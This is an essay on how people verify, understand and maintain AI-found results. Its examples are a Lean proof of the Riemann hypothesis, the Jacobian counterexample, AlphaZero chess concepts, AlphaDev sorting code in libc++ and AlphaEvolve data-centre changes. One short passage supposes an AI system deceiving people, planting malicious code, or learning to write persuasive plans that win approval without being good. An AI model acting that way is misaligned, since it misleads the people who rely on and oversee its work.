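Thomas Hales used a formal proof to settle a dispute. In 1998, he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74 per cent of space, the share that oranges fill in a greengrocer's stack. His proof combined about 300 pages of text with very large computer calculations. A panel of 12 referees spent years checking it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but could not check all of the calculations.

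Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof in a form that computers could check. He and more than 20 collaborators finished in 2014 and described the result in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017). In the process, they reorganised the argument and corrected errors in the original.

With Flyspeck, people understood the argument first and then used a machine to remove the remaining doubt. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the project as a test of whether a proof that people could understand but not easily check was genuine. The Riemann hypothesis reached mathematicians in the opposite order.

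### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and conjectured that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, it is zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,630 primes below one million, and the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error in counting primes up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

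On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained the statement, and number theorists had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the files. Two programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's version, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

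Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, and the readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition also passed all his checks. The original's length was therefore a poor guide to how much mathematics it contained. Making the proof as short as possible was also not the best way to make it readable, since the readable edition is much longer than the compact one.

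Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them.

| Result | Form of the proof | How well people could follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The Euler equations for fluids can break down in finite time | paper and Lean | readable |
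| The Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, can too | rough paper and Lean | general strategy clear |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Lean only | strategy still to be extracted |

For Navier–Stokes, the strategy is to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. For the Riemann hypothesis, Tao could say only that the proof seemed to draw heavily on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of results and conjectures connecting number theory with other fields.

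Within two days, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, written with three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which bounds a weighted sum over powers of primes. Such bounds are a natural approach, because a zero in the wrong place would make sums over primes swing too widely. The guide reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore follow the last part of the argument, but has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

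Explanations of this kind also need checking, because a Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying text is correct. OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result came with a written proof and a Lean proof, and Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two did not correspond. A reader could see that Lean had accepted the theorem and wrongly conclude that it had confirmed the written argument.

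On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). But it is too early to know whether the proof contains ideas that people can use elsewhere. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, attributes this uncertainty to the proof's length, breadth and rough state.

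### A counterexample explained by the next day

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes only a few minutes to check. Alpöge announced it on 20 July 2026, crediting the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it independently in Isabelle, another proof checker. The counterexample sends each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

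(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives is −2 everywhere, so the map is reversible in a small neighbourhood of any point. If the conjecture were true, the map would also be reversible as a whole. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input cannot be recovered from the output. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

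This proves that the conjecture is false, but it makes the formula look like a miracle. A determinant of this kind could have about 1,300 nonconstant terms, and all of them have to vanish, although each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

By the next day, Tao had written an explanation on his blog, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), building on others' work. The map is a disguised form of polynomial multiplication. Multiplying *a* + *bt* by *c* + *dt* + *et*² gives a cubic, and reversing this means splitting the cubic into a linear factor and a quadratic one. A cubic with three different linear factors can be split in three ways, depending on which factor stands alone, so the multiplication is not reversible as a whole.

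It is reversible nearby, though, as long as the quadratic factor does not share the linear factor's root. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor.

Two conditions turn this into a map of three-dimensional space:

*a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1 and *ad* + *bc* = 1.

The equation on the left keeps the two factors from sharing a root. It also rules out doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic one, which would leave the product unchanged. The equation on the right fixes the coefficient of *t* in the cubic. Together, the two equations leave three of the five numbers free. The outputs are the cubic's other three coefficients, two of them doubled.

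In the original formula, *x* is *a*, and the puzzling expression 1 + *xy* is *b*. The three points that land in the same place are the three ways of splitting *t* − *t*³/4, which has the factors *t*, 1 − *t*/2 and 1 + *t*/2.

One step still looks lucky. The pairs of polynomials that satisfy both conditions form a curved three-dimensional shape inside five-dimensional space, and the counterexample needs a polynomial change of variables that turns this shape into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao found one by calculation but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. He also reports that, of the three essentially different conditions one could use in place of *ad* + *bc* = 1, only this type works.

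In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used simple properties to explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formula. They left its coefficients as an open problem, but in Tao's account these follow from the rule for multiplying polynomials and the change of variables.

Tao's explanation shows which parts of the counterexample matter, although it doesn't make the counterexample any more certain. Someone looking for others could try multiplying polynomials of other degrees, an idea that would be hard to get from the formula alone.

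### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Tao could explain the Jacobian counterexample in terms mathematicians already had. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can also learn ideas they may have no words for.

When AlphaZero evaluates a chess position, its network produces lists of internal numbers. The researchers compared the lists for lines of play that AlphaZero selected with those for lines it rejected. They looked for weighted combinations of the numbers that separated the two groups, and treated each combination as a possible concept. To find unfamiliar concepts, they kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They also trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if that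 version then chose better moves in new positions.

In the final experiment, four top grandmasters solved chess puzzles based on some of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
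| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, which suggests that humans can learn at least some of what AlphaZero learned. But each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles before the lesson and as many after it, so grandmaster 4's gain was a single puzzle. The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the players may have grasped an idea, or they may have learned to recognise AlphaZero's style without knowing why its moves are good. To tell these apart, researchers could ask the players to explain the concept to other grandmasters, who would then solve the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

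### What people can do with a bare result

Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Alpöge's proof confirmed all their conclusions at once, and mathematicians can use these results without understanding the proof.

A test for prime numbers works the same way. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a certain quick calculation, repeated with enough different starting numbers, identifies primes without error if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later showed that it is enough to try starting numbers up to twice the square of the candidate's natural logarithm, which is about 106,000 numbers for a 100-digit candidate. Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis, so a programmer can now rely on the test without reading any of the 17 million lines.

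De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians want more than this. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, whose ideas people can grasp, pass on and use. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas behind it, so the two usually came together. They add in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

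"Empty" is too strong for a result that turned hundreds of conditional theorems into unconditional ones. The comparison with Simon also fits Lean less well than it fitted the computers of 1976, because anyone can rerun a Lean proof check with an independently written checker. But the argument is stronger for problems whose answers have few direct uses. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that solving the problem would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate. He saw its value mostly in the ideas people would develop while working on it, and feared that a solution produced mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

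A result that nobody understands is also harder to extend or repair. Once people saw the rule behind AlphaTensor's pattern for skew-symmetric matrices, they could extend it to every size, but its 47-product scheme has led to no such rule. If someone changes a definition or drops an assumption, Lean can show where the old proof fails, but not how to repair it. Hales and his colleagues could correct errors in the Kepler proof because they knew what each part was for.

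People who follow an argument are also more likely to notice that the theorem isn't the one they wanted. They may see that the proof is suspiciously easy, or that it never uses a condition that ought to matter. There was little danger of proving the wrong theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was already in mathlib and many experts had read it. The danger is greater when someone writes a new statement for each result. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026. As Torres notes, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote in mid-November that nobody had yet run the recommended checks on many of them.

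AI can reduce some of these problems. Sernau's team used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof drastically within days, and AlphaGeometry found an unnecessary assumption by tracing which facts its proof had used. Future systems may also extend and repair their own proofs, but people would still need to decide whether a formal statement means what they intended.

An argument that is readable but not completely checked may contain errors. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. De Toffoli and Duede accept this point and say that a real solution has to be both correct and intelligible.

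### Twenty minutes on video

Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, at the very least by saying which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She accuses OpenAI of neglecting this duty in its October release, which spread 372 results over 719 files and often left out where ideas came from.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned a similar expectation into a rule for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. They worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the public list STOC later posted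 has 1,665.

Authors may submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and have to disclose any substantial use of AI. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas and difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but have to give the talk themselves. The video cannot supply a proof that is missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

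This rule tests the authors rather than the theorem, so STOC could turn away a correct and important result because nobody could explain it well. That makes sense for a conference, where people meet to learn from each other, and the authors can still publish the proof elsewhere. The test is not very strict, because an author could rehearse a script written by a language model and a video doesn't allow follow-up questions. The organisers call the new policies experiments, and they won't announce decisions on the papers until February 2027.

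### Advice and plans have no such check

Once Lean has accepted a proof, the theorem can be trusted regardless of who wrote the proof or why, even if the system that found it was trying to deceive people. To guard against malicious code in Alpöge's files, the Lean community ran its checks on an inert copy of the proof.

Most advice cannot be checked this way. Suppose an AI system proposes a ten-year budget for a city. A program can confirm that the figures add up and that spending stays within legal limits, but not that the city will be better off. The council has to judge the plan by the system's reasons and track record. If nobody can follow the reasons, the council has only the track record, like Simon's admirers on Mars. An excellent record in mathematics would not help much, since Simon could be right about every theorem and still know little about cities.

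It is also harder to tell whether such a plan is good or only persuasive. In OpenAI's experiment with school mathematics, the researchers could tell which persuasive solutions were wrong because they knew the right answers. If a system learns to write plans that people approve of, some plans may win approval without being good, and there may be no right answers to check them against.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Even if Yudkowsky is right, many of the decisions people most want advice on can't be definitely tested.

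Once a theorem has a complete proof, understanding it adds nothing to the certainty that it is true. Tests of a design, however, usually cover only part of what matters, so understanding how the design works can be part of the evidence that it will work. When physicists simplified one of the machine-made designs for a gravitational-wave detector, they recognised a known way of reducing quantum noise. That gave them a reason to expect the design to work outside the simulator, which a high score in the simulator could not provide.

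## Putting machine-found code into software and chips that people maintain

Mathematicians can use a theorem without reading its proof, but programmers who adopt machine-found code may have to change it later if it fails, if processors or compilers change, or if colleagues edit the code around it. The fullest public record of this is for AlphaDev's sorting routines. They entered libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source compiler project LLVM, in April 2022, more than a year before the AlphaDev paper appeared, and the reviewers' messages about them are still public.

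### From processor instructions back to C++

AlphaDev wrote instructions for x86 processors, but libc++ also has to run on other processors, and its maintainers work in C++. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore translated the routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++. Each user's compiler produces new instructions from the C++ version, so the library contains none of AlphaDev's own, and the shortest program was not necessarily the best one to translate. For this reason, the researchers chose a 43-instruction routine for five numbers over their 42-instruction one.

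AlphaDev team member Marco Gelmi wrote the patch that entered the library, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022). It builds all three routines from two short helper functions. One puts two numbers in order. The other contains the swap move, AlphaDev's way of saving an instruction, and puts three numbers in order if the last two are already sorted. A one-sentence comment above the function states this assumption.

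The table follows the second helper through two inputs. The right-hand one breaks the assumption.

| Step | Starting with 9, 7, 8 | Starting with 9, 8, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the third number with the first | third is smaller | third is smaller |
| Set the smaller aside as *t* and put the larger in third place | 9, 7, 9 and *t* = 8 | 9, 8, 9 and *t* = 7 |
| Compare *t* with the second number | *t* is not smaller | *t* is smaller |
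| If *t* is smaller, leave the first two places alone; if not, move the second number to first place and put *t* in second | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 9 |

On the right, the 7 has disappeared and there are two 9s. When the last two numbers are in order, *t* can be smaller than the second number only if it came from the first position, so the function can safely leave it there. A programmer who reused the function without reading the comment could lose data without warning.

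The routine for three numbers sorts the last two and then calls this helper. The routine for five uses each helper three times. The routine for four is a standard sorting network of five compare-and-swaps, because AlphaDev found nothing shorter.

### Ten weeks of review

Gelmi submitted the patch on 24 January 2022 and said in its description that reinforcement learning had generated the functions. The reviewers' main requests were about the code's speed, tests and structure, not its origin.

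Reviewers soon noticed poor benchmark results for lists of four numbers. O'Dwyer (2022) replied in the same discussion that he thought slower sorting of tiny lists was a good trade for faster sorting of large ones, but added that he had only glanced at the code. Gelmi explained that the new routine did very well on random lists of four. It looked bad on fixed orderings because the benchmark sorted the same ordering repeatedly, which let the processor predict every jump in the old code. Real data would rarely be so repetitive.

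Louis Dionne (2022), who had the final say on the patch, asked whether the improvement basically came from replacing jumps with conditional moves. He found the approach sensible but asked for changes because he did not want an extra layer of functions in the library.

The most useful objection revealed a gap in libc++'s tests. Users of a sorting function can supply a comparator, a small function that decides which of two items comes first. Copying a comparator can be slow, so libc++ has a test that counts the copies. O'Dwyer read the patch, saw that it made unnecessary copies, and asked why the test had not failed. The test sorted only pointers, and the new code ran only on numbers, so the test never ran the new code. Another reviewer asked on LLVM's review page for tests on more kinds of data and admitted that the existing ones "might be lacking quite a bit".

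By 21 February, O'Dwyer wanted to put the patch on hold. He disliked how much it changed the comparator test, though he called that a bad reason for delay. His better reason was that the library would soon need a new version of its sorting function for a recent C++ standard, and he preferred to finish that first.

The AlphaDev team responded by narrowing the patch. From 30 March, Gelmi's version used the new routines only with simple comparators and included more tests. The final patch also required the data to be ordinary numbers that were small enough and stored side by side in memory. The library kept the old routines for everything else. Dionne accepted the patch on 6 April, calling it "a no-brainer" now that it was more conservative.

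The final patch added or removed 526 lines, 382 of them in two test files and 122 in the sorting code. Much of the work of adopting AlphaDev's routines therefore went into finding what the library's tests had missed, and those tests now also check code that people write.

### How much speed came from AlphaDev

Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70 per cent for lists of five numbers and about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than 250,000. The gain is far smaller for long lists because sorting them involves much more than the small routines. The measurements covered whole numbers of two sizes and floating-point numbers, on Intel, AMD and ARM processors.

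Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the conditional moves and the swap move for the speedup, without separating their effects. Conditional moves probably account for most of it. The old routine for three numbers could stop after two comparisons if the numbers were already in order, whereas the new one always makes three. The new one is still faster because it has no jumps for the processor to mispredict. The new routine for four numbers also avoids such jumps, and it contains no saving from AlphaDev. Programmers had published small sorting routines with handwritten conditional moves in 2019, so someone could have made a similar change to libc++ without AlphaDev. But Mankowitz and colleagues point out that nobody had changed these routines in over a decade.

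A second AlphaDev result, a hash function, went into Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library. A hash function turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that helps a program find the matching data. According to Mankowitz and Michi, AlphaDev's version is 30 per cent faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes. Hashing needs a different kind of check from sorting because there is no single right output for each key. A good function mainly has to avoid giving many keys the same number. If too many keys share a number, a typical lookup table still returns the right data but takes longer.

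Mankowitz and Michi also write that working with processor instructions becomes limiting as algorithms grow. They were already exploring how to improve C++ directly, which they expected to be more useful to developers.

### What maintainers did with the code

Libc++'s maintainers have since edited the routines much like any other code. In the 2022 review, Dionne wanted the old and new routines to share a name, but Gelmi replied that they could not, because only the old ones returned the number of swaps they had made. Dionne settled for a clearer name for the added layer, "maybe branchless" (*branchless* means without jumps). LLVM's change log shows that in February 2023 the maintainer Nikolas Klauser removed the swap counts for four and five numbers because nothing used them. In August 2024 he also removed the extra layer, which gave Dionne roughly the structure he had first asked for.

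Dionne undid that change three weeks later because it had caused a slowdown. Klauser (2024) restored it in October, in *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*. He wrote that the change was thought to slow small inputs but had also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones. Like O'Dwyer in 2022, he gave more weight to larger inputs.

In *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, Ashouri (2024), an outside contributor, had meanwhile proposed rewriting both helpers so that they would never swap equal numbers. The change also made the compiled routine for three numbers one instruction shorter on x86 processors, the same saving as AlphaDev's headline result for that routine. Klauser asked what the change improved, since nobody can tell whether two identical numbers have swapped places. Klauser closed the proposal in September, so the saving was evidently not enough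 to get it accepted.

The October 2024 edit also seems to have introduced a small error. Each helper now returns a flag meant to show whether it moved anything. The helper with the swap move returns "false" only if the third number is smaller than both of the others. This can't happen with ordinary numbers, because the function requires the second and third to be in order already, so the flag is always "true". With the input 1, 2, 3, nothing moves, but the new routine returns "true" and the ordinary routine beside it returns "false".

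The numbers still come out in the right order, so a test that checks only the sorted list would pass. At worst, a caller that uses the flag to recognise sorted data would do unnecessary work. A copy of LLVM's sorting file from 2025 or later still contains the error. A person made this mistake in a function of only a few lines, with the assumption written directly above it. A clear explanation makes machine-found code easier to maintain, but people can still overlook it when they edit the code.

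### A scheduling rule with four terms

AlphaEvolve avoids the translation step because it edits ordinary source code. One of the first results Google put to use was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. Each job needs processors (CPUs) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors, and engineers call them stranded.

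The rule gives every suitable machine a score, and the job goes to the machine with the highest. Let *c* be the share of the machine's free CPUs that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

For a job that needs 2 CPUs and 2 GB of memory, four machines would score as follows.

| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score | Left after the job |
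|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 8 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 6 CPUs, 6 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 4 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 CPUs, 2 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 4 GB | 0.25 | 0.5 | −3.25 | 6 CPUs, 2 GB |
| 2 CPUs, 2 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 | nothing |

The terms *m*/*c* and *c*/*m* add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of CPUs and memory, and to more when the shares differ. This penalises machines that would be left with plenty of one resource and little of the other. The terms *c* and *m* favour machines with a lot of room.

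In the last row, the job fits the machine exactly and would leave nothing stranded, yet the machine scores worst. Best fit, the textbook rule for packing bins, would choose it first. Engineers can easily find this preference by trying a few numbers, and then test whether it suits their jobs. This gives the scheduling formula a great advantage over FunSearch's shortest bin-packing formula. But engineers can't tell from the scheduling formula why weighting all four terms equally works well on Google's workloads.

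Google DeepMind tested the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, then on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used. Google then introduced the rule across its data centres, where it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

Google DeepMind preferred the formula to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose the machines, because the formula performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If the formula keeps sending jobs to the wrong machines, an engineer can calculate its four terms by hand, see which one is responsible and change it. A network has no single line to correct, and retraining it could change its behaviour on jobs it had handled well.

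### Faster kernels and a smaller circuit

AlphaEvolve also sped up the kernel, or chip program, that multiplies matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. In a simple version, multiplying two matrices with *n* rows using tiles with *t* rows means reading about 2*n*³/*t* numbers from slower memory. Larger tiles reduce these reads, as long as they fit in the fast memory. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the kernel reads about 34 million numbers with tiles of 64 rows and 17 million with tiles of 128.

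AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tiles for matrices of different shapes. Compared with the rule designed by Google's experts, it made the matrix-multiplication kernel 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by about 1 per cent. The tiles change only the order of the work, so a poor choice would waste time but, apart from rounding, would not change the product. Engineers could therefore concentrate on measuring the kernel's speed.

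AlphaEvolve edited FlashAttention, a kernel that carries out attention, the step in which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. It changed the intermediate code that a compiler had produced for the kernel. Engineers seldom read this code, and it controls the calculation itself, so a bad edit could make its results wrong. The edits made the kernel 32 per cent faster. Google DeepMind compared the edited kernel's results with those of the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

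The change to the TPU, Google's chip for machine learning, was much smaller. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. For example, if a circuit adds two numbers from 0 to 255, the sum is at most 510, which fits in nine bits, so a tenth bit would always be 0. The chip's designers confirmed that the edited circuit was correct.

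Design tools that work on the circuit at a later stage found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve's edit. The edit did remove the waste earlier, in code that engineers read. The result is better evidence that AlphaEvolve can work within a chip team's normal process than that it can find circuits people would miss.

### What made the changes acceptable

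None of these changes required anyone to trust a large, unfamiliar program. The table shows what engineers received in each case and what they could rely on.

| Change | What engineers received | Main evidence that it works | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting in libc++ | short C++ functions | tests by AlphaDev's team and the library | send all data to the old routines |
| Job scheduler | a formula with four terms | simulation, then measurements in use | restore the previous formula |
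| Matrix kernel | a rule for choosing tiles | construction, with timings for speed | restore the previous rule |
| FlashAttention | edits to a compiler's output | random tests and expert review | use the original output |
| TPU circuit | a small edit in Verilog | verification and designers' review | impossible once the chip exists |

A change that was weaker on one of these points had to be stronger on the others. FlashAttention's code was not in a language that engineers normally read, so experts had to check that it was correct for all inputs. A mistake in a manufactured circuit is permanent, so engineers need evidence that the design is correct before production. Google could use the scheduling rule without proof that it was the best possible, because it could measure the result and undo the change.

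Each change also had an owner with the knowledge and authority to refuse it. Dionne could send the sorting patch back until it met his conditions, and other maintainers could later rewrite it without consulting the AlphaDev team. If AlphaDev's instructions had gone into the library untranslated, fewer people could have reviewed or rewritten them.

Engineers can accept a detail they don't fully understand, even one that a person chose, if they can measure its effect and remove it easily. Gelmi found that removing the word "inline" from the helper functions slowed some tests on some processors. Dionne thought this should make no difference to the compiled code and suspected a fault in the compiler, but he agreed to keep the word if it helped.

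A larger and stranger design would be harder to accept. Google DeepMind announced the circuit that Jeff Dean called counterintuitive without explaining how engineers checked it, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineers came to understand it or relied on verification alone.

### More code than people can review

The libc++ review took more than ten weeks for 122 changed lines of sorting code and their tests. Much of that time was presumably spent waiting, but reviewers cannot check all the code that machines now write this closely.

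A project that reviewed its changes less closely could track how many it later reversed, but reversals are a rough measure of quality. A problem leads to a reversal only if someone notices it and considers it serious enough to undo the change. The misleading flag in libc++ has caused no reversal, because the lists still come out sorted. Dionne did reverse Klauser's simplification, but the project then decided to keep the simplification. A low rate of reversals also doesn't show whether reviewers understood the changes well enough to maintain them.

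AlphaDev's helper for three numbers is well suited to formal verification. A formal specification could require a proof at every call that the last two numbers are in order, and the proof checker would then reject any call that might turn 9, 8, 7 into 9, 8, 9. It would also catch the error in the flag, but only if someone had specified what the flag should mean.
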